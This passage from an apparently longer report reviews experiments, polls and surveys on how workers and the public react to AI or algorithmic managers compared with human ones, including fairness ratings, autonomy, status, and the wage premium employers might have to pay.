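Accounts of the study differ on how combining local and counterfactual explanations affected acceptance. According to the paper's abstract, the combination reduced the positive effects, whereas Macquarie University says that acceptance drops. Suppose that acceptance averages 4 points on a seven-point scale with a global factual explanation, and 4.5 when the explanation is made either local or counterfactual. If the benefits added up, an explanation that was both would score 5. A score of 4.7 would mean that the combination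 was less useful than expected but still the best of the four types. Only a score below 4.5 would mean that adding the second feature had lowered acceptance.

The researchers' own example does not settle this, and mainly shows that jargon is hard to read. They contrast a confusing message to a rider called Alex about "latency in the downtown zone" and an "optimal algorithm" with a clear one that advises accepting the next two orders within 30 seconds. But the confusing message is local and factual, while the clear one is tailored to Alex and says what would improve the rating, which is closer to the combination the researchers warn against.

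The participants in the follow-up study were real gig workers, but the decisions they judged seem to have been hypothetical. The abstract describes "a simplified scenario" and reports how far workers accepted the decisions, but it doesn't mention changes to anyone's orders or income. By the usual definition, this makes the study a scenario experiment. It can show which wording gig workers find more acceptable, but a rider who had actually lost a day's pay might be harder to satisfy.

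Greater acceptance is not always good for the worker. A rider whom the system has penalised by mistake needs enough detail to contest the penalty, and a short tip about accepting orders faster could distract from the error. A platform could show a brief message during a shift and keep the full record available for later. The experiment had no human manager giving the same explanations, so it did not test whether workers would accept them more readily from a person.

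### What short tasks leave out

A Mechanical Turk worker who received a wrong verdict lost $1.30 and faced no further consequences. A bad rating affects a courier for much longer. According to *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), complaints and satisfaction scores affect couriers' income, future orders and job security. A courier who has bought a car or motorbike for the job cannot treat an unfair decision as a small, one-off loss.

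Gig workers also deal with the algorithm far more often than people in these experiments did. Lindsey Cameron told Knowledge at Wharton that a ride-hailing driver might complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. At five shifts a week, that would be over 13,000 interactions in six months. With that much repetition, an irritation too slight to show up in a 15-minute task could become serious, or the driver could stop noticing it.

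The little evidence on what happens over time comes from Abel and colleagues, who contacted their volunteers again after a week. Among unpaid volunteers whose messages were rated below the median, those with an AI evaluator then spent 20% less time on a new task than those with human evaluators. Volunteers praised by AI still considered their evaluator less fair than those praised by people did. These results show that the first reaction does not vanish immediately, but the volunteers did not depend on the charity for a living.

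Dong and colleagues regard short, anonymous jobs as an advantage because workers can criticise a manager without risking future work. But such jobs also remove the dependence that makes drivers afraid. They may also hide the opposite problem, if workers tolerate worse treatment from a machine. A later experiment, *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), found that an AI manager could pay people much less without making them feel less motivated.

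Long experience also gives workers beliefs about the system that a brief task cannot create. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Work health and safety of food delivery workers in the gig economy* (2021) found that many riders treated the app's delivery times as firm deadlines and thought that missing them would harm their ratings and their access to shifts. Only 5% of surveyed riders said they never rushed. According to the report, the platforms meant the times only as estimates and did not lower riders' ratings or limit their shifts for missing them. The team planned a month-long trial with at least 10,000 riders to test whether messages explaining this would make them slow down, but the trial's registry entry gives no results.

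A platform could run a similar trial on aversion to AI managers. It could randomly assign drivers' appeals against suspension to a person or to software, with the same evidence, rules and response time for both. It could follow the drivers for a year, recording whether they accepted the decision, how much they worked and whether they left. Because the drivers' livelihoods would depend on the outcome, the platform would need to correct mistakes quickly, whether a person or the software made them.

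## Laboratory and scenario experiments on why people object to a machine in charge

Researchers can describe a workplace, or build a small one online, to compare human and machine managers without risking anyone's livelihood. People who read such descriptions often rate the machine as less fair or trust it less. Researchers have proposed five main reasons: machines lack human judgement, reduce people to numbers, leave them less freedom, lower their status and do not care about them. Of these, the loss of freedom has the best support from experiments in which people worked under a supposed AI. But in the most realistic experiment, an AI manager paid workers less than human managers did, and the workers showed no clear loss of motivation or sense of fairness. Aversion this weak could make people easier to underpay.

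### How the designs isolate the machine

In a typical scenario experiment, two randomly assigned groups read the same story with one detail changed. In one such story, Riley works in a coffee shop, and either "the manager" or "the algorithm" calls him in at a few hours' notice because more customers are coming. Nothing else differs, so any difference between the groups' average ratings, beyond chance, comes from who made the decision.

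Researchers often report the difference as Cohen's *d*, the difference divided by the standard deviation. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a gap of 0.75 points gives a *d* of 0.5. A random person from the human-manager group would then give a higher rating than a random person from the algorithm group about 64% of the time. With a *d* of 0.1, the figure is about 53%, close to the 50% expected if the groups didn't differ.

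The story fixes only the terms it states, and readers fill in the rest. If it doesn't mention how accurate the decisions are, they may assume that the algorithm makes more mistakes than a person would. A low rating could then reflect the mistakes they expect as well as a dislike of machines.

### Human judgement

Lee, who also led the 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers, used Riley's story and three others in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018). She ran the experiment in September 2016 with 228 Americans from Mechanical Turk. Each participant read one story, with either a human or an algorithm as the manager, and rated the decision's fairness from 1 to 7.

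| Decision | Human manager | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work in a factory | 6.21 | 5.90 | 0.31 |
| Calling in a café worker at short notice | 3.96 | 3.61 | 0.35 |
| Choosing job applicants to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 | 1.58 |
| Evaluating call-centre staff from recorded calls | 6.11 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

The gaps for hiring and evaluation are very large, with a *d* of roughly 1.2 and 2.4 respectively (calculated from the published test statistics). Lee had predicted the opposite, reasoning that an algorithm has no favourites. A few participants made that argument, but many more doubted that software could recognise a good applicant or interpret a tone of voice. One worried that an applicant could have "a great resume but not hit the key phrases".

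Lee found no significant difference between the human and algorithmic managers for the factory and café tasks, which she had chosen because they need only mechanical skills. But fewer than 30 people read each version, so the true gap for the café could plausibly be from 0.6 points in the algorithm's favour to 1.3 points against it. The short notice in the café seems to have mattered more than who gave it. Participants rated the human manager more than two points lower in the café than in the factory, and many complained about the notice under either manager.

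This suggests that gig workers may find a machine that assigns pickups more acceptable than one that judges their conduct and closes their accounts. However, the stories about hiring and evaluation did not include what the algorithm decided or how often it was right. It was reasonable in 2016 to doubt that software could judge a phone call, so participants may have given low ratings largely because they expected the algorithm to perform poorly.

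### Reducing people to numbers

An algorithm may also seem unfair because people think it reduces everything to figures and loses the context. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, called this reductionism and tested it in five experiments. They told 199 Mechanical Turk workers that a company was promoting or laying off half its staff, and that either managers or an algorithm chose which employees. Participants rated the algorithm's process as less fair than the managers' (*d* = 0.50). They thought the algorithm considered more factors, about 7.5 compared with 6, but paid less attention to qualities such as leadership and attitude.

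The effect was much smaller among 1,654 employees of a large private university, who knew that its personnel practices were about to change. They read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay, and rated an algorithm only slightly less fair than a human team (*d* = 0.11). They objected more to a process that used measures such as hours worked instead of qualities such as leadership (*d* = 0.18), whether an algorithm or a human team ran it. The two effects added up, so an algorithm that considered leadership should seem slightly fairer than a human team that counted hours. People who object to being reduced to a number are therefore objecting partly to what is measured, and human managers can use the same measures. Newman and colleagues call this a field experiment, but nobody's job or pay depended on the process, and only about 16% of the employees they contacted took part.

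In an experiment with 189 people, an algorithm set bonuses that staff could adjust by up to 10%, and participants judged this about as fair as a process with no human in it. They thought it fairer when staff made the decision and could consult an algorithm. A platform that promises human review of deactivations may gain little goodwill if the reviewers can hardly change anything.

Listing the criteria did not make the algorithm seem fairer either. The researchers told 213 students to prepare for a video interview that could lead to real job opportunities. When the students learned what the evaluator would look for, such as past accomplishments and tone of voice, they considered a human evaluator fairer. They rated the human half a standard deviation fairer than the algorithm when the criteria were listed, but not clearly fairer without the list.

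### Losing freedom under surveillance

Schlund and Zitek (2024) argue in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* that people feel freer under a human observer because they expect a person to understand them. Someone who fears that software will misread a harmless movement may avoid moving at all. Schlund and Zitek cite a student who tried to behave like a mannequin during exams monitored by an algorithm.

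The researchers tested the idea on students working over Zoom. Groups thought up themes for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" appeared to monitor them. The feed was just a Zoom account the researchers had created. After three minutes, every group received a message saying it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone inventing attractions for the park.

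Among 157 students, those under the supposed AI produced an average of 6.1 attractions, while those under the assistant produced 8.4 (*d* = 0.52). In the AI group 31% criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% in the assistant group. But the comparison was uneven, because the assistant joined the call only to deliver the message aloud, whereas the AI feed was present throughout and its message came in writing. Schlund and Zitek removed both differences in a repeat with 117 students. The AI group still produced fewer attractions, 6.2 against 7.7 (*d* = 0.43), and 12% criticised the monitoring, while nobody in the human group did. Students under the AI also reported less autonomy (*d* = 0.70).

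The loss of autonomy statistically accounted for the criticism but not for the lower output. Stress is another possible cause, since one student in the original experiment complained that the AI had made the task more stressful and less creative. The lower output is hard to call deliberate resistance without knowing what the students intended.

The purpose of the monitoring seems to matter more than who does it. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine selling by telephone while a person or an algorithm analysed some of their calls. When the analysis was used to evaluate their performance, people expected less autonomy under the algorithm (*d* = 0.30). When it was used only to give feedback to help them improve, there was no significant difference. Intention to quit averaged 4.3 on a seven-point scale under an algorithm that helped people improve and 4.9 under a human who evaluated them.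 Gig platforms mostly monitor workers to evaluate them, the kind of monitoring people disliked more.

### Lower status and a boss who doesn't care

Having an AI manager may also embarrass people. In *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024) report five preregistered studies in which people thought algorithmic management would lower a worker's status in the eyes of others. According to Analytics Insight's *What Happens When AI Starts Managing Humans?*, the experiments included live interactions with a manager built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Participants reported lower status and more negative emotions under algorithmic management, and they took being managed this way as a sign that the job was simple.

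If that is the reason, the loss of status depends on which jobs have AI managers and could shrink as more people in skilled jobs get them. In *robots at the helm*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, Raveendhran recommends emphasising that people in highly complex jobs use AI tools too. Status may have been part of what bothered Mahfoud, the former chauffeur in France who felt that driving for Uber had taken him down a level, but the kind of driving he did had also changed.

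Li and Bitterly, management researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, argue that workers trust AI managers less than human ones because they see them as less benevolent. They asked 400 American employees to imagine delivering food under either an AI system or a human regional manager, with the same pay and monitoring. Employees trusted the AI less even when both managers made the same decisions. In further studies with more than 1,500 employees, people strongly preferred a human when they wanted emotional support, such as in a crisis. For routine matters such as a request for time off, an AI could earn similar trust. The researchers' article does not report how large these differences were.

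Li and Bitterly also surveyed 400 delivery riders in Shenzhen and Linyi, China, a rare comparison within the same kind of gig work. An algorithm alone managed half of them. The others used the same app but also had human managers, who checked in with them daily, adjusted unfair assignments and helped them challenge penalties. Riders were more likely to trust this joint system when they could see the managers intervening. But the managers improved the riders' terms as well as showing concern for them, and a rider whose manager gets a fine cancelled has a good reason to trust the system even if the manager isn't especially kind.

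### An AI that paid less in Minecraft

Most of these experiments gave the AI and the human the same decisions to make or announce. A real AI manager might be harsher, and Dong and colleagues allowed for this in their 2025 experiment. They built a workplace in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things, and recruited 382 players as workers. Each worker had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe by any method, while a figure representing the manager watched.

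Beforehand, workers rated their own skill as beginner, intermediate or advanced. After each round, the manager put them in one of the same three categories, which paid nothing, 20 cents and 50 cents respectively. Workers reported their motivation before they received this evaluation and rated its fairness afterwards.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to four kinds of manager. The human managers were players who had done best in a training session, and some of them received an AI's recommendation before each decision. A rule-based AI judged how quickly workers progressed through the steps needed for a pickaxe. A decision-tree AI used a model the researchers had trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos. Workers saw a human figure if their manager was human, even with an AI advising, and a robot if their manager was an AI.

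| Manager | Workers | Evaluations of "advanced" | Average pay per round | Fairness and motivation, compared with human manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94 | 46% | 29 cents | |
| Human advised by AI | 95 | 31% | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| Rule-based AI | 98 | 1% | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| Decision-tree AI | 95 | 1% | 11 cents | Both lower |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers, yet Dong and colleagues detected no fall in motivation or perceived fairness. They attribute this to a muted emotional response. Workers under a human manager considered an evaluation much fairer when it matched their own estimate than when it was lower. Under the rule-based AI, this gap was less than half as large. The researchers suggest that people see less disrespect in a low rating from a machine because they do not think the machine intended any.

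One result supports this explanation. Fairness again depended strongly on the rating when a human manager delivered it, even if the rule-based AI had advised that manager. But the researchers found no clear muting among workers under the decision-tree AI, who saw the same robot, so knowing that a machine had rated them was not enough to mute the reaction. The rule-based AI's ratings may have seemed more plausible, or the decision-tree AI's deeper pay cut may have been too large to ignore. The researchers also inferred the emotional response from ratings of fairness, because they asked about enjoyment, effort, pressure and choice but not anger or hurt.

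The 40% cut was small in dollar terms because all participants also received a fixed $7.80. The rule-based AI reduced an average worker's total from about $8.67 to $8.34, or 4%. Many workers may not have noticed a loss. Of all the workers, 61% had called themselves intermediate, and the rule-based AI gave that rating 88% of the time. It was less likely than human managers to rate people above their own estimate, but the researchers found no evidence that it was more likely to rate them below it. Part of the pay gap therefore came from unexpectedly high ratings that workers under this AI seldom received and could not know they had missed. Workers who considered themselves advanced had more reason to be disappointed.

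The effect on motivation is also uncertain. The researchers estimated that motivation changed by −0.07 under the rule-based AI (95% interval −0.20 to 0.05) and by −0.14 under the decision-tree AI (−0.26 to −0.01). Only the decision-tree AI's effect was statistically significant, but the intervals overlap so much that workers may have reacted similarly to both AIs.

### How weak aversion could harm workers

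Resentment gives workers some protection, because a manager who underpays people may face complaints, slower work or resignations. If people take a low rating from software less personally, a company could use software to cut pay without provoking these reactions. Dong and colleagues call this "silent exploitation" and recommend auditing AI managers for it as well as for accuracy. The study of Uber drivers in Australia gave a similar explanation for why protest was rare there.

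However, no group in the experiment worked for a human who gave ratings as low as the rule-based AI's, and this argument needs that comparison. Workers might have tolerated the same small loss from a person. The researchers could have tested this by having a human manager deliver the AI's ratings unchanged.

Gig workers' behaviour also suggests that the effect has limits. Software helps set drivers' pay, yet pay is the leading cause of platform workers' protests in every region. Drivers can compare earnings with one another and track their own over many months, while the Minecraft workers spent about 40 minutes on the study and could not talk to one another or to their manager. The Minecraft workers were mostly young men, with an average age of 26, and did not depend on the game for a living.

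### Awards and bonuses

Other experiments kept the money the same. Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, put 556 American adults into teams of three to work out which of five cartoon suspects was a robber. They told each team that a human or AI manager would give £0.50 to the team's best player, but there was no manager, and the winner was chosen at random.

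Beforehand, participants rated managers at around 7 out of 10 on trustworthiness, competence and fairness, and generally rated humans higher than AI. Afterwards, winners thought better of their manager and losers worse, whether the manager was a human or an AI. Among participants who believed they had contributed more than their teammates but did not win, women marked down human managers more than AI managers. The response to the rule-based AI in Minecraft was similarly muted.

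The researchers also presented managers as male, female or of unspecified gender. Winners generally rated male managers best, while losers' opinions fell most for female AI managers. Workers' reactions to an AI manager may therefore depend partly on the name and face a company gives it. But Cui and Yasseri divided their sample by six kinds of manager, by whether participants won or lost, and by participants' gender. The resulting groups averaged only about 15 winners or 31 losers each, so the gender pattern needs to be confirmed in a larger study.

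Strobel (2025), in *The impact of process automation on performance*, studied the rigidity of an automated rule. The experiment paired 254 workers with 254 managers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker had 120 points, worth a cent each, and chose how many to give up as "effort". The manager earned two points for every point given up. If the worker's effort reached a threshold set by the manager, the experimenter paid the worker a bonus of 120 points.

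In the ordinary process, the manager set the threshold after seeing the worker's effort, while in the automated process the manager set it in advance and could not adjust it. Workers chose an effort level for each process, averaging about 62 points for the ordinary one and 51 for the automated one, or 17% less. Yet similar shares considered the two processes fair (84% and 81%), and workers were about equally confident of getting the bonus.

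Workers' expectations explain the drop in effort better than resentment does. Workers thought managers would set the threshold about 11 points lower in the automated process, which is almost exactly how much their effort fell. In fact, the managers' thresholds did not differ significantly. Strobel asked about expectations after workers had chosen their effort, so some may have given answers that justified their choice. A human also set every threshold, so the experiment tested reactions to a fixed rule rather than to a machine's judgement.

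### Imagined and experienced managers

Dong and colleagues found no significant difference between managers in their Mechanical Turk experiment and argued that scenarios exaggerate hostility to AI. Schlund and Zitek's results on autonomy suggest the opposite. The gap between algorithm and human was 0.30 standard deviations when people imagined evaluation at a call centre, 0.32 when they recalled being monitored in their own lives, and 0.70 when they worked under the supposed AI. The samples and tasks differed, so experience itself may not have caused the increase, but the objection clearly persisted once people started working.

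It does not arise under every AI manager. The Mechanical Turk workers reported similar autonomy under both managers, perhaps because they received a single verdict the next day, while the students received criticism as they worked. The rule-based AI in Minecraft watched people continuously, but their motivation, which the researchers measured partly by asking about choice, did not clearly fall. They could decide how to make the pickaxe, and that freedom may have mattered more to them than who was watching.

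The other explanations have had weaker tests under working conditions. Abel and colleagues' volunteers continued to doubt an AI's judgement, and some spent less time on messages that an AI would judge. Newman and colleagues' students expected an algorithm to score their interviews, but the researchers ended the session before recording anyone, so nobody received a score. The sessions with a GPT-3 manager tested status more directly, but they could not show whether feelings about status last through months of work. The Chinese riders' managers gave practical help, so the effect of their benevolence cannot be separated from the effect of that help.

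Many of these experiments also predate capable language models. Lee's data are from 2016, and Newman and colleagues had finished their work by March 2020. Schlund and Zitek had planned all four of their experiments by the end of November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Minecraft study is more recent, but neither of its AI managers was a language model.

Current AI models can read an application letter or discuss an evaluation with the worker, which weakens the objection that a machine can only count. The objections about lower status and lack of benevolence depend less on ability, because greater accuracy does not make a job more prestigious or convince workers that their manager cares about them. People's beliefs may also change more slowly than the technology, since Abel and colleagues' volunteers still had doubts in the summer of 2025.

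## Surveys and job-choice studies: how many would refuse, and at what wage

Most Americans say they would not work for an AI supervisor, but few studies have measured how much extra pay would change their minds. Job seekers in Massachusetts treated extensive digital surveillance as equivalent to a 16% pay cut, though a human manager could impose that surveillance too. A Dutch study held the monitoring constant and varied only whether people or an AI did it. Respondents thought a worker would like the job slightly less if an AI did the monitoring, but they did not think the job should pay more.

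### Polls of the public

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults on 19–23 March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Interviewers asked whether people would be willing to have a job where their direct supervisor was "an AI program that assigned your tasks and set your schedule". Eighty percent were unwilling, 15% were willing and 5% gave no opinion.

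At least three-quarters of every group in the results were unwilling. Among people with household incomes below $50,000, 20% were willing, compared with 11–13% in the higher income bands. Poorer people may be less able to turn down a job, or more used to having software set their shifts. Blue-collar workers were slightly more willing than white-collar workers (16% against 11%), but a gap that small could be due to chance.

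Younger adults say they know more about AI, but they are only slightly more willing to work for it. About 64% of adults born from 1997 to 2008 said they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI, compared with 29% of baby boomers. Yet only 18% of the younger group would accept an AI supervisor, compared with 13% of boomers.

The question doesn't specify the pay, whether anyone could overrule the AI, or what other jobs are available. Someone who answered "unwilling" might still take the job for $5 more an hour, or if their unemployment benefit ran out. Quinnipiac also did not ask about a human supervisor with the same powers, so some of the 80% may have been objecting to having someone else set their schedule. Some may already have such a job without thinking of it that way, since many firms told the OECD that they use software for managers' tasks.

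Doubts about accuracy are not the only obstacle. The same Quinnipiac poll asked people to suppose that an AI had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both an AI and a human. People might be similarly open to a supervisor who uses AI, but the question about supervisors did not offer that choice.

YouGov asked about individual management tasks in an online survey of 1,126 US adult citizens on 26–29 June 2026. Respondents had signed up to take surveys, and YouGov weighted the results to match the population. Among workers, 61% said they definitely would not let AI decide whether they or a coworker lost their job, and 49% said the same about a raise or promotion. Fewer ruled out the everyday tasks in the table, and willingness varied greatly with how often people used AI.

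| Task for the AI | All workers: definitely unwilling | Daily AI users: definitely or probably willing | Never use AI: definitely or probably willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign daily tasks and set the schedule | 31% | 69% | 14% |
| Evaluate job performance | 42% | 59% | 8% |
| Monitor productivity and report to the manager | 43% | 55% | 18% |

The 31% in the first row is compatible with Quinnipiac's 80%. YouGov's figure leaves out workers who said "probably not", and YouGov asked about handing over one task, whereas Quinnipiac described an AI as the direct supervisor. People may accept software that plans their day if they still have a human boss.

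The order of the tasks resembles that in Lee's 2018 scenarios, where people minded an algorithm assigning work much less than one judging applicants or staff. AI has become far better at judging written and spoken language since then, so doubts about its ability probably don't fully explain the difference. A wrongful layoff can lead to someone losing their home, which is much worse than a week with a bad schedule, and workers may want a person to answer for decisions that serious.

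The table does not establish that using AI makes people more willing to accept AI managers. People who like AI are more likely to use it daily, and daily users may have jobs in which an AI manager would have less power over them. Changes in opinion over time also give little support to this idea. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, while the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

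Company surveys can show much more favorable views of AI managers. HR Dive reports that 38% of respondents to a survey by CalypsoAI, an AI security company, would prefer an AI manager to a human one. In a survey of more than 900 US workers by Resume Now, a careers website, over half believed AI could make better promotion decisions than humans. These companies benefit from interest in AI at work, so their figures deserve less weight than Quinnipiac's random sample. CalypsoAI's question may also have led respondents to think of a particular boss they disliked.

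### What people expect from an AI manager

Before their Mechanical Turk experiment, which found no significant difference between human and AI managers, Dong and colleagues surveyed 488 UK citizens chosen to resemble the population in age, gender and education. Sixty-six percent disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, but only 34.5% disapproved of AI assistants and 29.6% of AI co-workers. Most of the opposition was therefore to AI as a manager rather than to working with AI in general.

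Factors other than AI may explain part of the gap. Dong and colleagues cite research in which people who imagined themselves in a low-status position felt less in control and expected more hostility from others. Having a manager puts people in such a position, unlike having an assistant, so they might also be warier of a new human manager than of a new human assistant. The question about managers also mentioned replacing people, which may have made respondents think about job losses.

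The researchers then examined which beliefs correlated with rejecting AI managers. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

| Belief about AI managers | Correlation with accepting them |
|---|---|
| They would deprive me of autonomy | −0.46 |
| They would leave me no channel to appeal | −0.43 |
| They would disrespect me | −0.40 |
| They would be competent to do their job | 0.15 |

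Views about autonomy account for about 21% of the variation in people's willingness to accept an AI manager, and views about competence account for about 2% (the squares of the correlations). Whether someone thought an AI could do the job was therefore a poor predictor of whether they would accept it. The weak correlation for competence also suggests that many people who dislike AI did not call AI managers incompetent. This is some evidence against the possibility that the correlations arose only because people who dislike AI agree with any criticism of it, even if the particular complaint does not matter to them.

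As with gig workers' complaints, the concerns about appeals and autonomy are partly objections to the terms of work, while the concern about disrespect is closer to an objection to being managed by a machine. Respondents imagined an AI manager with whatever terms they expected, so the 66% combines both kinds of objection. The researchers submitted the paper in May 2023, so these expectations predate the latest systems.

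### Drivers who already have one

*Algorithmic control and gig workers* (2021) surveyed 621 Americans who were driving for Uber at least once a week in April and May 2019, and so had direct experience of being managed by software. It distinguished between two kinds of control. Gatekeeping decides who may start or continue working, through document checks, background checks and suspensions. Guiding influences how people do the work, through ratings, feedback and suggestions.

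Drivers reported how much of each kind of control they experienced and how legitimate they considered the app's control, judged by its fairness and its effects on their autonomy and privacy. Drivers who reported one standard deviation more gatekeeping typically gave a legitimacy score 0.39 standard deviations lower, while those who reported one standard deviation more guidance typically gave a score 0.48 standard deviations higher. The analysis adjusted for other differences between drivers, including income and overall job satisfaction. Drivers who considered the control legitimate were more likely to intend to stay and less likely to use workarounds.

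These drivers, like the workers in YouGov's poll, seemed to mind software less when it organised their work than when it could end it. In Britain, autonomy was the concern most closely tied to rejection, but it had almost no further link to the drivers' legitimacy score once the researchers accounted for fairness and privacy. Perhaps drivers took the freedom to choose their hours for granted, or people who valued autonomy differently had already left. The two surveys measured autonomy differently, so this contrast is only suggestive.

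Among drivers who considered the system equally legitimate, those who received more guidance used more workarounds. They may have learned from the feedback what the app measured, and so how to manipulate it. Cram, Wiener and colleagues, in *Examining the Impact of Algorithmic Control on Uber Drivers’ Technostress*, analysed the same survey and found that both kinds of control were associated with more stress. Some of this stress was positive (drivers felt challenged) and some was negative (they felt threatened).

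The survey cannot establish that gatekeeping made the system seem illegitimate. Drivers who already thought Uber unfair may have paid more attention to its power to suspend them. The researchers tested whether legitimacy was more likely to cause drivers' intentions and workarounds than the reverse. Their original model fitted better, but comparing models on answers from a single survey gives weak evidence of cause. Every driver had the same AI manager, so the results concern which of its powers drivers minded, not whether they would have preferred a human. Uber has changed its pay and the information it gives drivers since 2019.

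### Putting a price on surveillance

In economics, a compensating wage difference is the extra pay a worker needs to accept a job with an unpleasant feature. If most people prefer day shifts, for example, a warehouse may have to pay more for night shifts that are otherwise identical. Similarly, a worker who would take a job under a human manager for $20 an hour, but wants at least $22 to do it under an AI manager, has a compensating wage difference of $2 an hour.

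Ordinary pay records seldom show the wage at which workers would accept an AI manager, because jobs differ in many ways at once. Skilled workers may have both higher pay and more tolerable bosses, which can make it look as if people accept less money to have a worse boss. Job-choice experiments avoid this problem by using hypothetical jobs and varying each feature at random.

For *Worker Voice, Surveillance, and Remote Work*, Lewis (2023) recruited current and former clients of an employment centre in Holyoke, Massachusetts. Each participant chose nine times between two hypothetical 40-hour jobs that resembled their own but varied in pay, monitoring, remote work and ways for staff to influence the company. If someone chose a job at $20 an hour with basic monitoring over an otherwise identical one at $23 with extensive digital surveillance, avoiding that surveillance was worth at least $3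 an hour to them. Lewis combined many such choices to estimate how much pay people would give up on average.

On average, participants treated extensive digital surveillance, rather than a basic weekly productivity check, as equivalent to a 16% pay cut. A job with extensive surveillance at $20 an hour was therefore about as attractive as one with only the weekly check at $16.80. Participants valued avoiding this surveillance more than being able to work remotely (13%), and several times as much as having a union (3%). Preferences varied considerably, and those who most wanted a say in the company also tended to want more freedom from surveillance.

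The choices were hypothetical and the participants had responded to an email, so the exact percentages may not apply to real job offers. But most participants seem to have paid attention. By chance, some of the pairs differed only in pay, and 85% of the participants who saw such a pair chose the better-paid job.

The 16% is the extra pay workers want in return for more surveillance, regardless of who imposes it. It helps explain why gig workers might demand higher pay to accept constant tracking, but it does not measure how much more they would want if software tracked them instead of a person.

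### Changing only who does the monitoring

In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of AI itself. In October and November 2025, 2,172 members of a randomly recruited Dutch survey panel read about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker in a large factory. They rated the job, then learned that the factory was introducing a system to watch for hazards such as faulty machinery, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue, and to give advice, such as taking a break. Nikolova randomly varied whether trained human supervisors, an AI or both would do the monitoring and advising, and respondents then rated the job again.

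Respondents who read about the AI expected the worker to be less satisfied than did those who read about human supervisors, by 0.15 standard deviations. They also expected the worker to find the job less meaningful (by 0.11) and less useful to society (by 0.10). These differences are small; the one for satisfaction is roughly a sixth of a point on the seven-point scale. Doubts about the AI's performance do not explain the lower ratings, because respondents considered it as effective as the human supervisors. They did, however, consider it less respectful of workers' privacy and dignity.

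Adding human supervisors to the AI hardly helped. The combined system lowered expected satisfaction by 0.12 standard deviations, and lowered the other two ratings by about as much as the AI alone did. Nikolova had expected the supervisors to soften the effect. Perhaps they didn't because the AI still watched the worker continuously and the supervisors, unlike the Chinese delivery riders' managers, had no penalties or unfair assignments to correct.

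Respondents also chose a fair monthly wage for the worker before and after learning about the safety system. The type of monitoring made little difference to their answers. Judging by the standard error, AI monitoring could have lowered the average fair wage by up to about €33 a month or raised it by up to about €15, compared with human monitoring. The average before respondents learned about the system was around €2,840, so even a €15 rise would be only about 0.5%. Where humans and AI worked together, the wage respondents considered fair was, if anything, slightly lower.

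This is evidence against a large premium for that job, but it has two weaknesses as a measure of what workers would demand. Respondents chose from wage bands €500 wide, so someone who thought the worker deserved another €50 would probably have picked the same band again. More importantly, they were judging fair pay for somebody else. A person can think €2,800 is fair pay for an assembly-line worker under either system and still refuse to work under the AI for less than €3,000. The AI in the story also gave only safety advice, a much milder power than setting pay or firing someone.

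The Dutch and American results would be consistent if employers had to pay workers much more to accept close monitoring but only a little more to accept monitoring by a machine. However, the 16% and the 0.5% are not directly comparable, because the studies took place in different countries and Lewis measured what people would choose for themselves, while Nikolova measured what they considered fair for another person.

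A better test would offer people the same job under a human or an AI manager at different wages and record which offers they accepted. Researchers at the University of Pavia and Harvard Business School registered a study of this kind, *AI as Manager and Job Preferences*, for September and October 2025. They planned to show participants real and hypothetical job offers that varied in pay, flexibility and type of manager. The registry entry contains no results.

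### When employers would have to pay a premium

Even if most people dislike AI managers, employers may not have to pay more for jobs that have them. Suppose there are 100 workers and 100 jobs, and 15 of the workers do not mind an AI manager. If only 10 of the jobs have AI managers, employers can fill them all at the ordinary wage with workers who do not mind, even though the other 85 workers would want higher pay to take them. The example uses Quinnipiac's 15%, although being willing to have an AI supervisor is not quite the same as being indifferent to having one.

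Suppose 40 jobs have AI managers and 15 workers do not mind having one. Employers must then attract 25 reluctant workers to fill the remaining jobs. Suppose the least reluctant wants an extra 10 cents an hour, the next 20 cents, and so on up to $8.50 for the most reluctant. The 25th wants $2.50, so if employers pay everyone in these jobs the same, all 40 workers receive a premium of $2.50 an hour, including the 15 who would have taken the jobs without it.

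The premium depends on the last worker employers need to attract, not on the average worker. In this example, the 100 workers would want an average premium of about $3.66. But employers would pay no premium if they had 10 jobs to fill and $2.50 if they had 40, though a survey could find the same hostility in both cases.

Employers would also compare the premium with what the software saves them. If replacing human managers saved $1.50 an hour for each worker, they would stop at 30 jobs, where the premium reaches $1.50, because going further would cost more than it saved. Workers' reluctance would then limit the spread of AI managers without a protest or a law, but only because workers could work elsewhere.

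The example assumes that workers can choose freely between jobs that are identical apart from the manager, and that they know which kind of manager they will have before they accept. The second assumption often fails, and workers cannot demand a premium for working under an AI manager if they do not know they will have one. In a national survey described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 76% of Americans said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants. The Minecraft experiment by Dong and colleagues, in which a rule-based AI cut pay by 40%, suggests that workers might also fail to react to lower pay once they have started.

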